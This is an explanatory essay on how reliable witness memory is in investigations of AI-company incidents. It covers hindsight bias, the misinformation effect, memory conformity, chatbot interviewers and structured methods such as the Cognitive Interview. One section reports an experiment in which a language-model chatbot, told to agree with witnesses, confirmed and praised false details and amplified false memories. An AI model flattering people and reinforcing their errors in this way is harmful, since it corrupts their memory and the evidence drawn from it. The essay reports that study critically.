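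Research on adults in this area is thin. Dilevski, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Adult memory for specific instances of a repeated event*, found only 12 studies. Their methods differed widely, but their results consistently showed that adults remember what happened across a series of events better than what happened on one occasion within it. The marketing participants also had advantages over the manager, because they had only four visits to keep apart and knew from the start that someone would interview them.

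On this evidence, her statement that Daniel reassured her at a review is more reliable than her statement about which review it was. The calendar and the minutes should establish the date. This matters because if Daniel spoke at the review after the approval, his reassurance cannot have been a reason for it, even if she sincerely remembers it as one.

### Remembering a forecast

The manager's "one in five" is the weakest part of her answer, because she now knows that the run went wrong. People who know an outcome tend to overestimate how foreseeable it was or how far they foresaw it themselves, which is called hindsight bias. Dean's testimony may contain an example. He told the Senate he had warned Nixon in September 1972 that the cover-up might unravel, but in the transcript he predicts that "nothing is going to come crashing down". Neisser could not tell how much Dean had altered such things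 deliberately and how much his memory had changed.

Fischhoff and Beyth (1975), in *I Knew It Would Happen*, showed that people without Dean's motives do the same. Before Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, they asked students in Israel to estimate the probability of various outcomes, such as a meeting between Nixon and Mao. After the visits, they asked the same students to recall their estimates as exactly as they could. The students remembered giving higher probabilities than they had to events they believed had happened and, to a lesser extent, lower probabilities to events they believed had not. Among those who answered three to six months after predicting, 84% showed the bias. Few students recalled being much surprised by anything.

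A related experiment, in *Hindsight ≠ Foresight* (1975), tested judgement instead of memory. Fischhoff gave people a short account of the 1814 war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal and asked how likely each of four endings had been. Those who did not know the ending gave a British victory a probability of about 34%, compared with 57% among those who had read that the British won. In a second experiment, Fischhoff told participants to answer as they would have done without knowing the ending, but knowing it still biased their answers.

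Later studies also found hindsight bias and suggest that the effect is modest. *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias* (Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues, 2004) combined 95 studies and found an average effect of 0.39 standard deviations, which is between small and medium by the usual conventions. *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias* (Chen, Kwan and colleagues, 2021) repeated Fischhoff's second experiment with 890 participants and found the bias again.

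The bias can be dangerous for an honest witness. If the manager originally thought the chance of trouble was one in twenty but now remembers it as one in five and says so, she has wrongly told a possible plaintiff that she knowingly accepted a serious risk. Her answer would also mislead an investigator looking for causes, who might conclude that the company ignored a known danger when nobody had recognised it.

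Personal involvement can instead make an event seem less foreseeable in hindsight. Mark and Mellor (1991), in *Effect of Self-Relevance of an Event on Hindsight Bias*, asked people about lay-offs at a factory. Workers who had lost their jobs called the lay-offs less foreseeable than those who had kept them, and people in the surrounding community called them the most foreseeable. A manager who fears blame may likewise come to believe that nobody could have seen the failure coming. An investigator therefore cannot correct a remembered estimate such as "one in five" by subtracting a standard amount.

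A staff member's actions at the time are better evidence of how worried she was than her later memory. She might have ordered extra monitoring, asked for a second opinion or written a probability in the risk register before the run began. If she did none of these things, she may still have been worried, but her memory of worry is weak evidence by itself.

### Giving a reason

Her last claim is that she approved the run because the evaluation results were good. Even with a perfect memory, she could be wrong about this, because she may never have known everything that influenced her.

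*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) makes the classic case that people often don't know why they acted as they did. In one study, shoppers compared four identical pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row and said which was the best quality. From left to right, the pairs received 12%, 17%, 31% and 40% of the choices, so position clearly mattered. Nobody gave position as a reason, and almost everyone denied its influence when the researchers suggested it. Nisbett and Wilson argued that people often explain their behaviour using general ideas about what would plausibly cause it. They pointed out that outsiders asked to guess why somebody did something tend to give the same reasons as the person who did it.

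Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task*, asked people to explain choices they had not made. They showed 120 participants pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which was more attractive. In three of the 15 trials, the researchers used sleight of hand to give participants the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed no more than 26% of the swaps. In the rest, they gave reasons for choosing the face in front of them, and some praised features, such as earrings, that only the rejected woman had. The researchers call this choice blindness.

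Critics of the stocking study say it tested the wrong kind of knowledge. A shopper who compares the pairs one after another and settles on the last may know exactly what she looked at, without knowing that people in general favour the right-hand end. Smith and Miller argued in *Limits on Perception of Cognitive Processes* (1978) that researchers should ask when people can report on their thinking, instead of concluding that they can't. Ericsson and Simon partly answered this question in *Verbal Reports as Data* (1980). They held that people can report the information they were paying attention to, especially during the task or soon after it, and that reports become unreliable when people are asked about something they never attended to.

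The choice blindness experiment is limited evidence, because picking a face is a trivial decision and some participants may have noticed a swap and been too polite to mention it. It also shows only that people can invent reasons for a choice they did not make, which does not prove that their reasons for real choices are false. Petitmengin, Remillieux and colleagues (2013), in *A Gap in Nisbett and Wilson's Findings?*, repeated the experiment but had an interviewer help some participants describe in detail how they had chosen. Those participants detected 80% of the swaps, so how a person is questioned evidently matters.

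A manager is unlikely to forget whether she approved a training run, but she could more easily forget which version of the plan she approved, and then defend the one in the file. There is more reason to trust her account of why she chose a plan than the shoppers' accounts of why they chose stockings, because she probably thought about the choice for longer, argued about it with colleagues and had to justify it at the time. She may still not know what decided it. She may have been influenced by two senior colleagues having already signed, a close deadline or the success of the previous twenty runs, but cite good evaluation results because they sound more respectable.

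The more factual parts of her explanation are therefore the most reliable. She can probably say which results she looked at, which options she considered and whom she consulted, and access logs can confirm some of it. Her stated reason needs a different check, against her other decisions. If she had held back a similar run with equally good results, or approved one with worse results, something else was influencing her. An investigator can also ask a colleague who played no part in the decision to guess her reason. If the colleague gives the same one, it may still be true, but the manager's answer adds little to what any outsider would have assumed.

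### How far this applies to engineers

None of these experiments tested engineers on a safety decision. Most participants were students or other young adults, and they recalled short conversations, staged visits and films, or explained choices with no consequences. Workplace investigations depend on this kind of memory. *Similarity is associated with where repeated-event memories fall on the semantic–episodic continuum* notes that inquiries into accidents at work often need a witness to recall one working day among many like it, but its evidence on how well people do this does not come from AI companies either.

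Engineers might do better than the students in some respects. They understand the subject, and Christensen-Szalanski and Willham's (1991) meta-analysis of 122 studies found less hindsight bias among people familiar with the task. Engineers also talk about important decisions for weeks. Dean's best testimony concerned a report he had rehearsed, so an engineer who presented the case for a run may remember that presentation well. But these discussions can also spread mistakes between colleagues, and an engineer who has studied the failure for months has far more hindsight than a student who has read one sentence about a war.

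An AI company that records its launch reviews could do the missing study. It could ask attendees, one month and three months later, what others had said, what they themselves had expected, and why they had agreed. It could then score the first two answers against the recording and any forecasts written beforehand. The study would have to include runs that went well, to separate ordinary forgetting from the effect of knowing about a failure.

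## How do questions, colleagues and records change an account?

The manager's memory of approving the run would be imperfect even if she spoke to nobody after the failure. But by the time an investigator reaches her, she will have read the incident channel, attended a review and answered colleagues' questions, and she may have picked up false details from any of these. Psychologists call it the misinformation effect when such details enter a person's account of an event.

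The misinformation effect is well established. *What Fifty Years of Research on the Misinformation Effect Can Tell Us* combines results from 480 studies, with 59,079 participants in total, and finds an average effect of 0.735 standard deviations, nearly twice the average for hindsight bias. The results vary so much that the review suggests treating the misinformation effect as a family of related effects.

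### How a false detail becomes a memory

Suppose the monitoring system raised two alerts before the approval, and an engineer later writes in the incident channel that there were five. The manager will probably notice the mistake if she clearly remembers two, but if her memory has faded, she has nothing to check the message against. Some weeks later she remembers the number five but not that she read it in a message. When an investigator asks how many alerts she saw, she says five and believes she is remembering what she saw.

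She was mistaken about where the number came from, which psychologists call a source monitoring error. Loftus, Sutton and colleagues (2025), in *The history of an idea*, report that people accept false details more readily when they encounter them long after the event. Repeating a false detail also makes people more likely to accept it, especially if it comes in different forms, such as first in writing and then in speech.

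A question can also introduce a false detail. Loftus and Palmer (1974), in *Reconstruction of Automobile Destruction*, showed 45 students films of car crashes and asked how fast the cars had been going. The average estimate was 40.8 miles per hour when the verb in the question was "smashed", 34.0 when it was "hit" and 31.8 when it was "contacted". Speed is hard to judge, so the verb may only have influenced a guess.

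Their second experiment tested whether the wording had a lasting effect. They showed 150 students a crash and asked 50 of them the "smashed" question, 50 the "hit" question and 50 nothing about speed. A week later they asked whether there had been broken glass, which there had not. Sixteen of the "smashed" group said yes, compared with seven of the "hit" group and six of the group not asked about speed. Changing one word roughly doubled the errors, although most of the "smashed" group still answered correctly.

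An investigator who asks the manager "Why did you ignore the alerts?" suggests to her that she saw and ignored them. The investigator can avoid suggesting either by asking "What did you know about the alerts, if anything?"

### Changed memory and compliance

The manager might also say "five" while remembering two, because the investigator seems sure and she doesn't want an argument. The forensic psychologist Gisli Gudjonsson called this compliance, and distinguished it from suggestibility, in which the person comes to believe what the questioner implied. In the test for his suggestibility scale, published in 1984, the tester presents people with a short story and asks misleading questions about it. The tester then tells them they have made mistakes and repeats the questions to see whether they change their answers.

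Expert witnesses have used the scale to argue that someone was or wasn't suggestible in a particular interview. Loftus and colleagues doubt that the scale can support such claims, because people who are easily misled in one kind of memory test are not especially likely to be misled in another. An investigator therefore has no good way to identify suggestible engineers in advance.

Compliance is easier to correct than a changed memory. A compliant witness still has her original memory and may report it to a less intimidating interviewer, but a witness whose memory has changed will sincerely repeat the error to everyone. Their answers can look identical in a transcript.

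Wiechert, Verschueren and colleagues (2026), in *The misinformation effect*, tested whether misled witnesses misremember or just comply with the experimenter. Participants watched a car accident made in the video game *Grand Theft Auto*, then read statements from supposed fellow witnesses, some of which named the wrong traffic sign. Misled participants chose the correct sign less often. The researchers then repeated the experiment with more answer options and had participants bet points on their answers, which gave them a reason to report what they really remembered. The effect shrank but did not disappear, so compliance explains only part of it. Compliance may matter more when an employee talks to her employer's lawyer, because she has more to lose than a participant in an online experiment.

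### Witnesses who talk to each other

Witnesses' accounts tend to converge when they discuss an event, an effect called memory conformity. Gabbert, Memon and Allan (2003) demonstrated this by showing the two members of each pair different films of what seemed to be the same event. Each film contained details that the other lacked. Some pairs then discussed what they had seen, and everyone took a memory test alone. *Recounting a Common Experience* reports that 71% of those who had talked mentioned at least one thing they could not have seen. In *The intoxicated co-witness*, Bartlett, Gawrylowicz and colleagues (2021) used the same kind of design and found that people who had talked in pairs recalled more misleading details than people who had not.

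Some of these participants may have made a reasonable inference, since it is sensible to believe a partner who says she saw a theft. But when the listener reports the theft as something he saw himself, one observation looks like two to an investigator.

Discussion can also remove errors. *Recounting a Common Experience* describes studies in which pairs of witnesses gave more accurate testimony when interviewed together than separately, because partners caught each other's mistakes. Engineers who compare notes may likewise give a more accurate account. But the investigator no longer has independent accounts, so if Daniel and the manager agree after talking, their agreement adds little to what either said alone.

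### Can a warning undo the damage?

Most investigators arrive after staff have already talked to each other, so they need to know whether warning them about misinformation still helps. Blank and Launay's *How to protect eyewitness memory against the misinformation effect* (2014) combined 25 papers in which researchers warned people, just before a memory test, that they had or might have received false information. It measured the effect of misinformation as an odds ratio, where 1 means no effect. Warnings reduced the ratio from 3.40 to 1.47 for memory of the original details, and from 4.84 to 2.10 for acceptance of the false ones.

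Suppose 80 of every 100 people would answer correctly if nobody misled them. Based on the first pair of ratios, about 54 would answer correctly if they were misled without a warning, and about 73 if they were also warned. Warnings did little harm to memory for details that the researchers had not misrepresented.

The most effective warnings explained why the researchers had planted false details, but only three papers tested these and an investigator cannot honestly give one. An investigator also usually doesn't know which details are false, as the researchers did. In most of the papers, participants took the test within 15 minutes of receiving the misinformation, whereas staff may spend weeks rereading the same thread. Loftus and colleagues say that a warning given afterwards works less well against a false detail that people have seen repeatedly, unless the warning identifies that detail.

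There is some evidence that investigators could reduce the effect of misinformation by warning witnesses about it. In *Sensitization instructions can reduce the misinformation effect*, Spearing, Mah and colleagues designed instructions suitable for real interviews, which also made a witness's confidence a better guide to accuracy. Smołka and Rubínová told participants only that other people's reports might not match the event and that they should rely on their own memory. This general warning reduced acceptance of false details about one occasion in a series, which is close to the manager's problem with her launch reviews.

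Warning people before they encounter misinformation may work even better. In *Warning before misinformation exposure modulates memory encoding*, an early warning raised participants' accuracy from 37% to 59% on details they were misled about, close to the 64% for details they weren't misled about. The study had only 43 participants, and Loftus and colleagues report that such warnings lose their effect after long delays. But a company could add one to its incident channel with almost no effort.

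### The value of a first account

Wixted, Mickes and Fisher argue in *Rethinking the Reliability of Eyewitness Memory* that this research has given witnesses an undeserved bad reputation. They point out that a laboratory can contaminate a DNA sample, yet nobody concludes that DNA evidence is inherently unreliable. They hold that a witness's memory is reliable the first time it is tested, provided that it has not been contaminated, the test is done properly, and the tester takes account of how sure the witness is.

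In the trials of 161 people whom witnesses had wrongly identified and DNA later cleared, every witness was confident. Information about the first identification was available for 57% of these cases, and in all of those the witnesses had initially been uncertain at best. Those mistakes were detectable, but the courts relied on the later, more confident testimony.

Recognising a face is a different task from explaining a decision. A police line-up contains people known to be innocent, so a witness who picks one of them is clearly wrong. There is no equivalent check on an answer to "Why did you approve the run?" But Wixted and colleagues also cite studies of recall, including one in which people described a meeting at a training centre for US federal investigators 3 to 43 days later. Of the details that could be checked against records, 87–88% were correct. In another study, 90% of the statements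 witnesses made without qualification were correct, compared with 65% of those they prefaced with words such as "I think" or "maybe". Interviewers should therefore include these words when they write down what a witness says.

These findings support trusting an engineer's early account of who attended a launch review and what they discussed, but not her account of her reasons or her forecast, because minutes can't confirm either.

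Critics mostly dispute how often real cases meet the conditions. *Reasons to Doubt the Reliability of Eyewitness Memory* (2018) accepts much of the argument but warns that overstating witnesses' reliability is as risky as understating it. *Rethinking the Confident Eyewitness* questions how often investigators obtain an uncontaminated account at all. Wixted and colleagues themselves describe a case in which investigators did not. After the murder of the Swedish foreign minister Anna Lindh, 29 witnesses waited together and talked before police interviewed them. Only 58% of the details they gave matched the security footage, compared with 87% in a study of Norwegian armed robberies. The OpenAI researchers whom METR interviewed were more like the Swedish witnesses, because they had already been studying the attack.

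Evidence is mixed on whether an early account also protects the memory itself. Brackmann (2016) cites several studies in which recalling an event soon afterwards made people more resistant to later misinformation. *Timing of pre-retrieval warnings matters in reducing memory errors* (Wulff, Karanian and colleagues, 2025) describes the opposite, with an early test making people more susceptible, and the fifty-year review found no significant difference overall. The case for a prompt initial account therefore rests on the dated record it creates. Investigators can see what the witness said before any later influence, even though giving the account may not have made her less open to it.

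### Contamination inside an AI company

Engineers begin discussing an incident while it is still happening, usually in a chat thread. *Online misinformation can distort witnesses’ memories* found memory conformity in online discussions too, so typing instead of talking does not prevent it. But chat messages carry timestamps, unlike spoken conversations between bystanders to a robbery. If the manager says "five alerts", the investigator can check whether somebody posted that number before she first mentioned it.

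Many technology companies then hold a group review, at which staff agree on an account of the failure. This is a good way to find technical causes, and colleagues may correct each other's errors. But the order in which people speak can affect what they report. *Online misinformation can distort witnesses’ memories* describes an early experiment in which pairs took turns to answer, and whoever answered first strongly influenced the other. If a senior manager opens the review with her explanation, the engineers who follow may adjust theirs, either to go along with her or because their memories have changed. Investigators can avoid this by collecting individual accounts before the review.

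*Blame Conformity* points out that interviewers can themselves contaminate a witness's account by passing on what another witness said. Its experiment found that a fellow witness's false statement could lead people to blame an innocent bystander. Telling an employee "Daniel says you were told about the alerts" carries a similar risk.

The review usually produces a timeline, which staff may treat as settled because it looks official. Discover's *Even With Police Body Cam Footage, Witnesses Can Be Misled* describes an experiment in which a falsified police report misled volunteers even though the video did not support it. Those who identified more with the police relied more on the report. An engineer who trusts the team that wrote the timeline may likewise accept it even where the logs contradict it.

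AI models increasingly write the first draft of the timeline or meeting notes. This makes sources harder to trace, because people lose track of what they wrote themselves. In a study of 184 people, *The AI Memory Gap* (2025) found that participants often misremembered which of their ideas and texts they had produced alone and which with AI. An engineer who drafts her incident notes with an assistant may later be unable to say whether an explanation was hers or the model's.

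A faulty summary of a witness's own interview could be worse still. In *Self-delivered misinformation*, researchers secretly altered three of each participant's answers about a film, then asked the participant to explain them. Almost everyone noticed or corrected at least one change, but participants who missed a change often later remembered the altered version. A witness who is asked to approve an AI-written summary should therefore have the recording or full transcript to check it against.

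### Logs before or after the first account

Police forces have argued for years about whether officers should watch their body-camera video before giving a statement, and the same question arises about engineers reading logs before giving theirs. The US Department of Justice sets out three options: officers never watch the video first, they may always watch it first, or they give an account from memory, then watch it and add a supplement that marks what they changed. Upturn, a civil rights and technology group, proposed a similar two-step process called "clean reporting" in *The Illusion of Accuracy*.

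Those who favour letting officers watch the video before giving their account argue that memory is poor in a crisis. MCCA (2024), an association of big-city police chiefs, cites a study of more than 100 officers involved in shootings, 94% of whom reported distorted perceptions before or while firing. Anderson (2025) notes that officers also fear any mismatch with the video will make them look dishonest.

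Adams, Paterson and MacDougall (2020), in *Law and (rec)order*, fitted 97 students with chest cameras and showed them a theft in virtual reality. A week later, half wrote an initial statement. Half of those who had written one, and half of those who hadn't, then watched their own footage while the rest watched a nature film. Everyone then wrote a final statement or revised their initial one.

| Final statement | Watched own footage | Did not watch it |
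|---|---|---|
| Correct details, on average | 42–47 | 29 |
| Share of details that were correct | 97–98% | 89–91% |
| Share of correct details that the camera had missed | 4% | 8% |

The footage made statements fuller and more accurate, but it also led students to leave out true things that the camera had not recorded, even when they had already written an initial statement. Students who had written one deleted an average of 2.3 correct details after watching the video, while those who watched the nature film deleted almost none. The deleted details survived only in the first version, so it is worth keeping unchanged.

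For an engineer, the equivalent of an off-camera detail is a doubt she never typed or a remark in a corridor. If she reads the logs first and finds no support for it, she may leave it out, and investigators will lose information they needed from her. Logs can also mislead her in a way that body-camera video rarely misleads an officer. The video shows roughly what the officer was facing, but an AI agent's logs may contain thousands of actions that nobody at the company saw until after the incident. Reading them gives her knowledge she did not have when she made the decision.

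The evidence therefore favours taking the witness's initial account before showing her any records. The investigator can then show her the messages and dashboards she saw at the time, which may remind her of more, and finally the logs and timelines compiled since the incident. The witness should mark each addition to her account and say what prompted it. The investigator shouldn't expect her to recall exact times or software settings unaided, so those questions can wait for the records.

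Taking an account before showing the person the records works only if the investigator accepts honest discrepancies. Police1's *Researchers* describes a field experiment with about 100 Dutch officers and recommends that officers give an initial report before watching the video. It also warns that they may deliberately give less detail to avoid mistakes that the footage would reveal. Engineers who expect a lawyer to compare every sentence with the logs could easily do the same.

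### Chatbot interviewers

An AI company might use a chatbot to take initial accounts because it could question hundreds of staff on the first day, but the chatbot could also give them false memories. *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories* (Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024) tested this risk on 200 people who had watched a silent video of an armed robbery. One group went straight to a memory test. The others first answered 25 questions, five of them misleading, through an online form, a chatbot with a fixed script, or a chatbot that used a language model to comment on their answers. One misleading question asked about a camera where the robbers "dropped off the car", although they had arrived on foot.

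| Group | False details accepted at once | After a week |
|---|---|---|
| No questions | 10.8% | 20.4% |
| Online form | 21.6% | 29.2% |
| Scripted chatbot | 26.8% | 28.4% |
| Language-model chatbot | 36.4% | 36.8% |

The researchers had told the language-model chatbot to agree with participants and reinforce their answers. When someone accepted the false car, the chatbot confirmed the detail, elaborated on it and praised their attention. A human interviewer who did this might cause just as much harm. The scripted chatbot, which gave no feedback, did not differ significantly from the online form, so the harm seems to come from the agreement and praise rather than from typing answers to a machine. The experiment does not show how a language model would perform if told to ask open questions and never confirm an answer.

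Loftus and colleagues describe a 2025 experiment in which people saw photographs and then versions that AI had edited or turned into video. Many remembered details from the altered versions, such as a woman's smile that was not in the original photograph. Staff who watch an AI-generated reconstruction of an incident before an interview could misremember the incident in a similar way.

The agreeable chatbot also made false memories harder to spot. Participants who had talked to it were about twice as confident in their false memories as those who had answered no questions, though still less than half as confident as in their true ones. An investigator could still learn something from a witness's confidence after such an interview, but less than research on first accounts suggests.

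## Which interview methods produce more accurate detail?

An investigator can avoid leading questions and still learn very little, because witnesses who expect short questions give short answers. *Evaluation and Field Implementation of the Cognitive Interview* (Fisher and Geiselman, 1988) analysed 11 recorded interviews by experienced robbery detectives in Florida. The detectives usually began by asking what had happened, but soon turned to direct questions such as "Was he wearing jeans?" On average, they asked the next question one second after the witness stopped talking.

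The psychologists Fisher and Geiselman had been working on an alternative, the Cognitive Interview, since the early 1980s. It rests on two principles of memory. A cue works better the more it shares with the original memory, and a detail that one cue fails to bring back may come back with another. The first version had four instructions for the witness: picture the setting again, report everything, tell the events in different orders, and describe them from different viewpoints. After studying the detectives' recordings and the best interviewers in their own experiments, they added guidance on how to run the conversation.

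### The Cognitive Interview step by step

Suppose an investigator uses the method with the manager who approved the training run. The investigator first builds rapport by asking some easy questions and explaining what the interview is for. This makes witnesses more comfortable and also helps them remember, because anxious witnesses search their memory less effectively. Memon (2023), in *Interviewing to elicit best evidence*, a talk to Britain's Rail Accident Investigation Branch, adds that a witness needs to trust both that the interviewer is dependable and that he wishes her well.

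The interviewer then hands control to the manager by explaining that she was present at the incident and the interviewer was not. The interviewer asks her to do most of the talking, volunteer whatever comes to mind and say "I don't know" instead of guessing. These instructions have to be explicit because people often expect an investigator to lead with questions. According to Memon, letting the witness lead also gives interviewers less opportunity to steer the conversation toward a theory they already hold.

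The interviewer asks the staff member to return to the approval in her mind before she describes it. She might recall where she was sitting, what else she had to finish that day, how she felt about the deadline and what she was thinking. Fisher and Geiselman suggest starting with the day as a whole and then moving towards the event. Imagining the setting is enough to supply memory cues, so she doesn't have to go back to the meeting room.

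In the next step, free recall, the witness tells the whole story without interruption, including details that seem trivial or incomplete. Fisher and Geiselman warn that a witness who has been cut off several times learns to shorten her answers to fit the few seconds she expects to get. The interviewer notes questions for later and waits about five seconds after she stops in case she has more to say. Fisher and Geiselman regard this first narrative mainly as a way to plan the rest of the interview, because it shows which scenes she remembers best.

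The interviewer then returns to those scenes one at a time, in an order that suits her memory. If she is picturing the monitoring dashboard, the interviewer asks all the questions about it before moving on to her conversation with Daniel. A fixed list of questions would make her jump between the two, and each jump takes effort she could have spent remembering. When she offers an impression, such as "Daniel seemed sure", the interviewer asks what he said or did to make her think so.

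Once the engineer has run out of details, the interviewer asks her to search again in a different way. She could work backwards from the approval, or go through the week again, describing only who spoke to whom. Asking the same question in the same words tends to produce the same answer. Asking her to take another person's viewpoint is riskier. In one experiment with children aged 7 to 12, that instruction accounted for 31 of the 51 details they invented. Fisher and Geiselman considered it reliable with adults, but an engineer who tries to see the review through Daniel's eyes could easily report what she assumes he knew.

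Finally, the interviewer summarises the witness's account and asks her to correct it. This catches mistakes in the notes and gives her another chance to remember something. The interviewer also leaves contact details, since the witness may recall more over the following days.

### How much more do witnesses remember?

The main review of the evidence is Memon, Meissner and Fraser's *The cognitive interview* (2010), which combined 46 published studies covering 2,887 participants. Compared with a structured interview that lacked its memory techniques, the Cognitive Interview increased the number of correct details by 1.20 standard deviations, conventionally a large effect, and the number of incorrect details by 0.24, a small one.

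If the numbers of details follow a bell curve, an effect of 1.20 means that the average person in a Cognitive Interview reports more correct details than about 88% of people in the comparison interview. An effect of 0.24 means that the average person also reports more incorrect details than about 59% of them, where 50% would mean no difference. An earlier meta-analysis of 42 studies found a similar pattern, with 85% of details correct in the Cognitive Interview and 82% in standard interviews. The Cognitive Interview therefore gives investigators a longer account of about the same accuracy, usually with a few more mistakes.

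Fisher and Geiselman compared their revised interview with their first version in a laboratory study. Sixteen students watched a film of a robbery and described it two days later. The revised interview produced an average of 57.5 correct details and 12.0 incorrect ones, compared with 39.6 and 9.4 for the first version. The increase in correct details was statistically significant, but the increase in errors was not.

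Watching a film differs from witnessing a crime, so the researchers also tested the revised method with working detectives. *Field Test of the Cognitive Interview* (Fisher, Geiselman and Amador, 1989) compared interviews of real victims and witnesses by seven trained detectives and nine untrained ones. Training consisted of four one-hour group sessions and individual feedback on a practice interview. The trained detectives obtained an average of 39.6 facts per interview, 47% more than before training and 63% more than their untrained colleagues.

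Nobody had filmed the crimes, so the researchers checked statements against other sources, such as other witnesses. They could do this for 325 statements from 24 interviews. These sources supported 93.0% of the statements made before training and 94.5% of those made after it. Memory conformity may have inflated these figures, but it would affect both. The test was small. Only eight of the 24 interviews took place after training, and three of the ten detectives chosen for training did not finish it.

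The Cognitive Interview may also make people harder to mislead. Fisher and Geiselman staged an interruption in front of 42 students and later asked them about it, slipping a correct or incorrect detail into some questions. On a final test, students given correct details outscored those given incorrect ones by 60 percentage points if they had not used the method's memory techniques, and by 40 points if they had. The students used the techniques before they were given the false details, so the experiment does not show that an interviewer can remove errors an engineer has already picked up from an incident channel.

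### Written forms for large groups

An AI company may have a hundred people who know something about an incident but only two trained interviewers. Police forces faced the same problem after attacks and large accidents, and some now use the Self-Administered Interview, a booklet that witnesses complete on their own. Witnesses mentally return to the setting, write an account in their own words, sketch the scene and then answer prompts about anything they may have left out.

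Horry, Hughes and colleagues (2020) found in *A Meta-Analytic Review of the Self-Administered Interview©* that the interview booklet increased correct details by 0.99 standard deviations and incorrect details by 0.75. Witnesses who used it reported about 23 more correct details and three more incorrect ones, and accuracy fell by around two percentage points. Most of the studies compared the booklet with a simple request to write down everything. In the three comparisons with other structured questions, the booklet had no clear advantage, so a company might do nearly as well with a sensible form of its own.

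Witnesses who had completed the booklet also gave about half a standard deviation more correct details in a second account than those who had not, and their accounts were more accurate. These results are more encouraging than the mixed evidence on whether early recall protects people against misinformation. But everyone in these studies completed the booklet within an hour of the event, and Horry and colleagues cite research in which it helped less after a delay of a day or more. The benefit is unknown for an incident that a company discovers two months late. Two members of the research team helped to develop the booklet and own its copyright, though they provide it free. Studies involving them or their co-developer did not produce significantly larger gains in correct details than other studies.

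Workplace accidents are closer to AI lab incidents than street crime is, and their investigators depend heavily on testimony. In a survey, 186 Canadian investigators estimated that workers' accounts made up about 60% of the evidence they collected. The first experiment on witnesses' memory for an industrial accident compared a standard company form with one derived from the Cognitive Interview. Witnesses reported significantly more correct details on the new form, but those who completed the standard form were more confident in what they had written.

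*The Self-Administered Witness Interview Tool (SAW-IT)* (MacLean, Gabbert and Hope, 2019) adapted the police booklet for workplaces by adding a checklist of possible contributing factors, such as equipment, working conditions, documentation and people. Students watched a film, just over a minute long, of a forklift truck hitting someone in a timber yard. The 46 students who used the new form reported an average of 20.0 correct details, compared with 14.3 for the 58 who used a form modelled on a construction company's. In both groups, about 85% of the factual details reported were correct.

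The new form also drew out nearly three times as many opinions, 10.9 per person against 4.0. Opinions such as "the driver was going too fast" can suggest a line of inquiry, but an investigator has to separate them from observations. The results are less promising for an AI company on procedures and resources, where students using the new form gave an average of 2.5 opinions but almost no correct details. But a short film of a forklift shows little about a company's procedures, so the experiment barely tested whether such a form helps people remember an approval process.

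### Expectations about people

In the same experiment, the students read a file about the forklift driver between watching the film and writing their reports. Some read that he had a clean record, and others that he had caused two accidents and a near miss. Those who read the bad record attributed 47% of the cause to him on average, compared with 27% among those who read the clean one. They attributed 18% to the pedestrians, compared with 33% in the clean-record group. The bad record also led students to portray him as more dangerous, both in their opinions and in details they invented.

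The driver's record made no significant difference to the number of correct or incorrect details the students reported about the film. Their interpretation of the accident changed more than their memory of its visible facts, so an account can get the facts right and still blame the wrong person. MacLean and colleagues had hoped that the more demanding form would reduce this bias, but they had excluded 49 of the original 153 students for misjudging the driver's record, which left too few to test it.

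Investigators have expectations too. MacLean (2010) surveyed professional investigators for the dissertation *Investigating Industrial Investigators*. They said they typically knew the people and equipment involved before starting a case, and mostly considered this knowledge an advantage. MacLean then had students and professionals investigate a simulated accident, after telling some of them that a worker or a machine had a poor safety record. This information biased both groups.

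MacLean also taught some participants about tunnel vision, the tendency to look for evidence that fits an early theory and overlook evidence that does not. The lesson reduced the bias. MacLean, Brimacombe and Lindsay (2013) later published the research as *Investigating Industrial Investigation*. The result suggests that a short lesson is worthwhile, but a simulated case cannot show how long the effect lasts or whether the lesson works on an investigator who has known the worker for years.

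Fisher and Geiselman advise interviewers to treat each witness as if that witness were their first source of information. An internal reviewer at an AI company may already know which team has a reputation for rushing its launches. That reputation could be relevant, but the reviewer should not mention it to witnesses, and would do better to learn it after the first interviews. The advice is harder to follow when the subject is technical, because an interviewer who knows nothing about training runs will miss much of what an engineer says. A reasonable compromise is to study the systems beforehand but wait to read other people's explanations of who was at fault.

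### PEACE and the training of investigators

The Cognitive Interview assumes that the witness wants to help. Police also interview people who may not, and for this England and Wales adopted a broader model called PEACE in the early 1990s, after courts had overturned several notorious convictions that rested on unreliable confessions. The letters stand for its five stages:

1. **Preparation and planning**: the interviewer decides what the interview needs to cover and reviews the evidence.
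2. **Engage and explain**: the interviewer builds rapport and explains the purpose and the procedure.
3. **Account, clarification and challenge**: the person gives an account, the interviewer asks for more detail, and only then raises any contradictions.
4. **Closure**: the interviewer summarises the account, invites corrections and explains what will happen next.
5. **Evaluation**: the interviewer considers what the account adds to the investigation and how well the interview went.

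Unlike accusatory interrogation, PEACE aims to obtain information rather than a confession. Interviewers do not lie about the evidence or press people to accept a theory, but they can still be firm. If the manager says she never saw the alerts and the logs show that she opened the alerts page, the interviewer shows her the entry and asks her to explain it. She may have an innocent explanation, such as opening the page by accident.

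Accident investigators learn a similar sequence. Godley and Walker (2023), in *Cognitive Interviewing*, a set of training slides from the Australian Transport Safety Bureau, state that the bureau uses the cognitive approach for all its interviews. The slides rank questions by how much freedom they leave the witness, and advise investigators to start with the freest. Fitted to the manager's case, the ranking looks like this:

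| Type of question | Example | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Free recall | "Tell me everything you can remember about approving the run." | First |
| Broad open question | "What can you tell me about the monitoring?" | To explore a topic |
| Framed open question | "What happened between the second review and your approval?" | To explore one period |
| Closed question | "How many alerts did you see?" | To fill gaps |
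| Leading question | "Did Daniel tell you the alerts were noise?" | Last resort, treating the answer with caution |

The slides also tell investigators to avoid negative questions such as "You didn't see the aircraft, did you?", loaded questions such as "How badly did the pilot fly?", and asking several questions at once. After the first account, the investigator goes back through the timeline in short sections, repeating a fact from each and asking for more. Each pass can focus on something different, such as what the witness was doing, saying or thinking. According to Godley and Walker, interviewers often skip this step, although it "always gets additional information". This claim is based on the trainers' experience, not an experiment.

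The bureau advises investigators to compare a witness's confidence on one point with her confidence on another, rather than simply trust confident witnesses. Some people sound sure of everything, so an investigator who does not know a witness can learn almost nothing from her overall manner. If an engineer is certain about the evaluation results but hesitant about the date of a meeting, that difference helps the investigator decide what to check.

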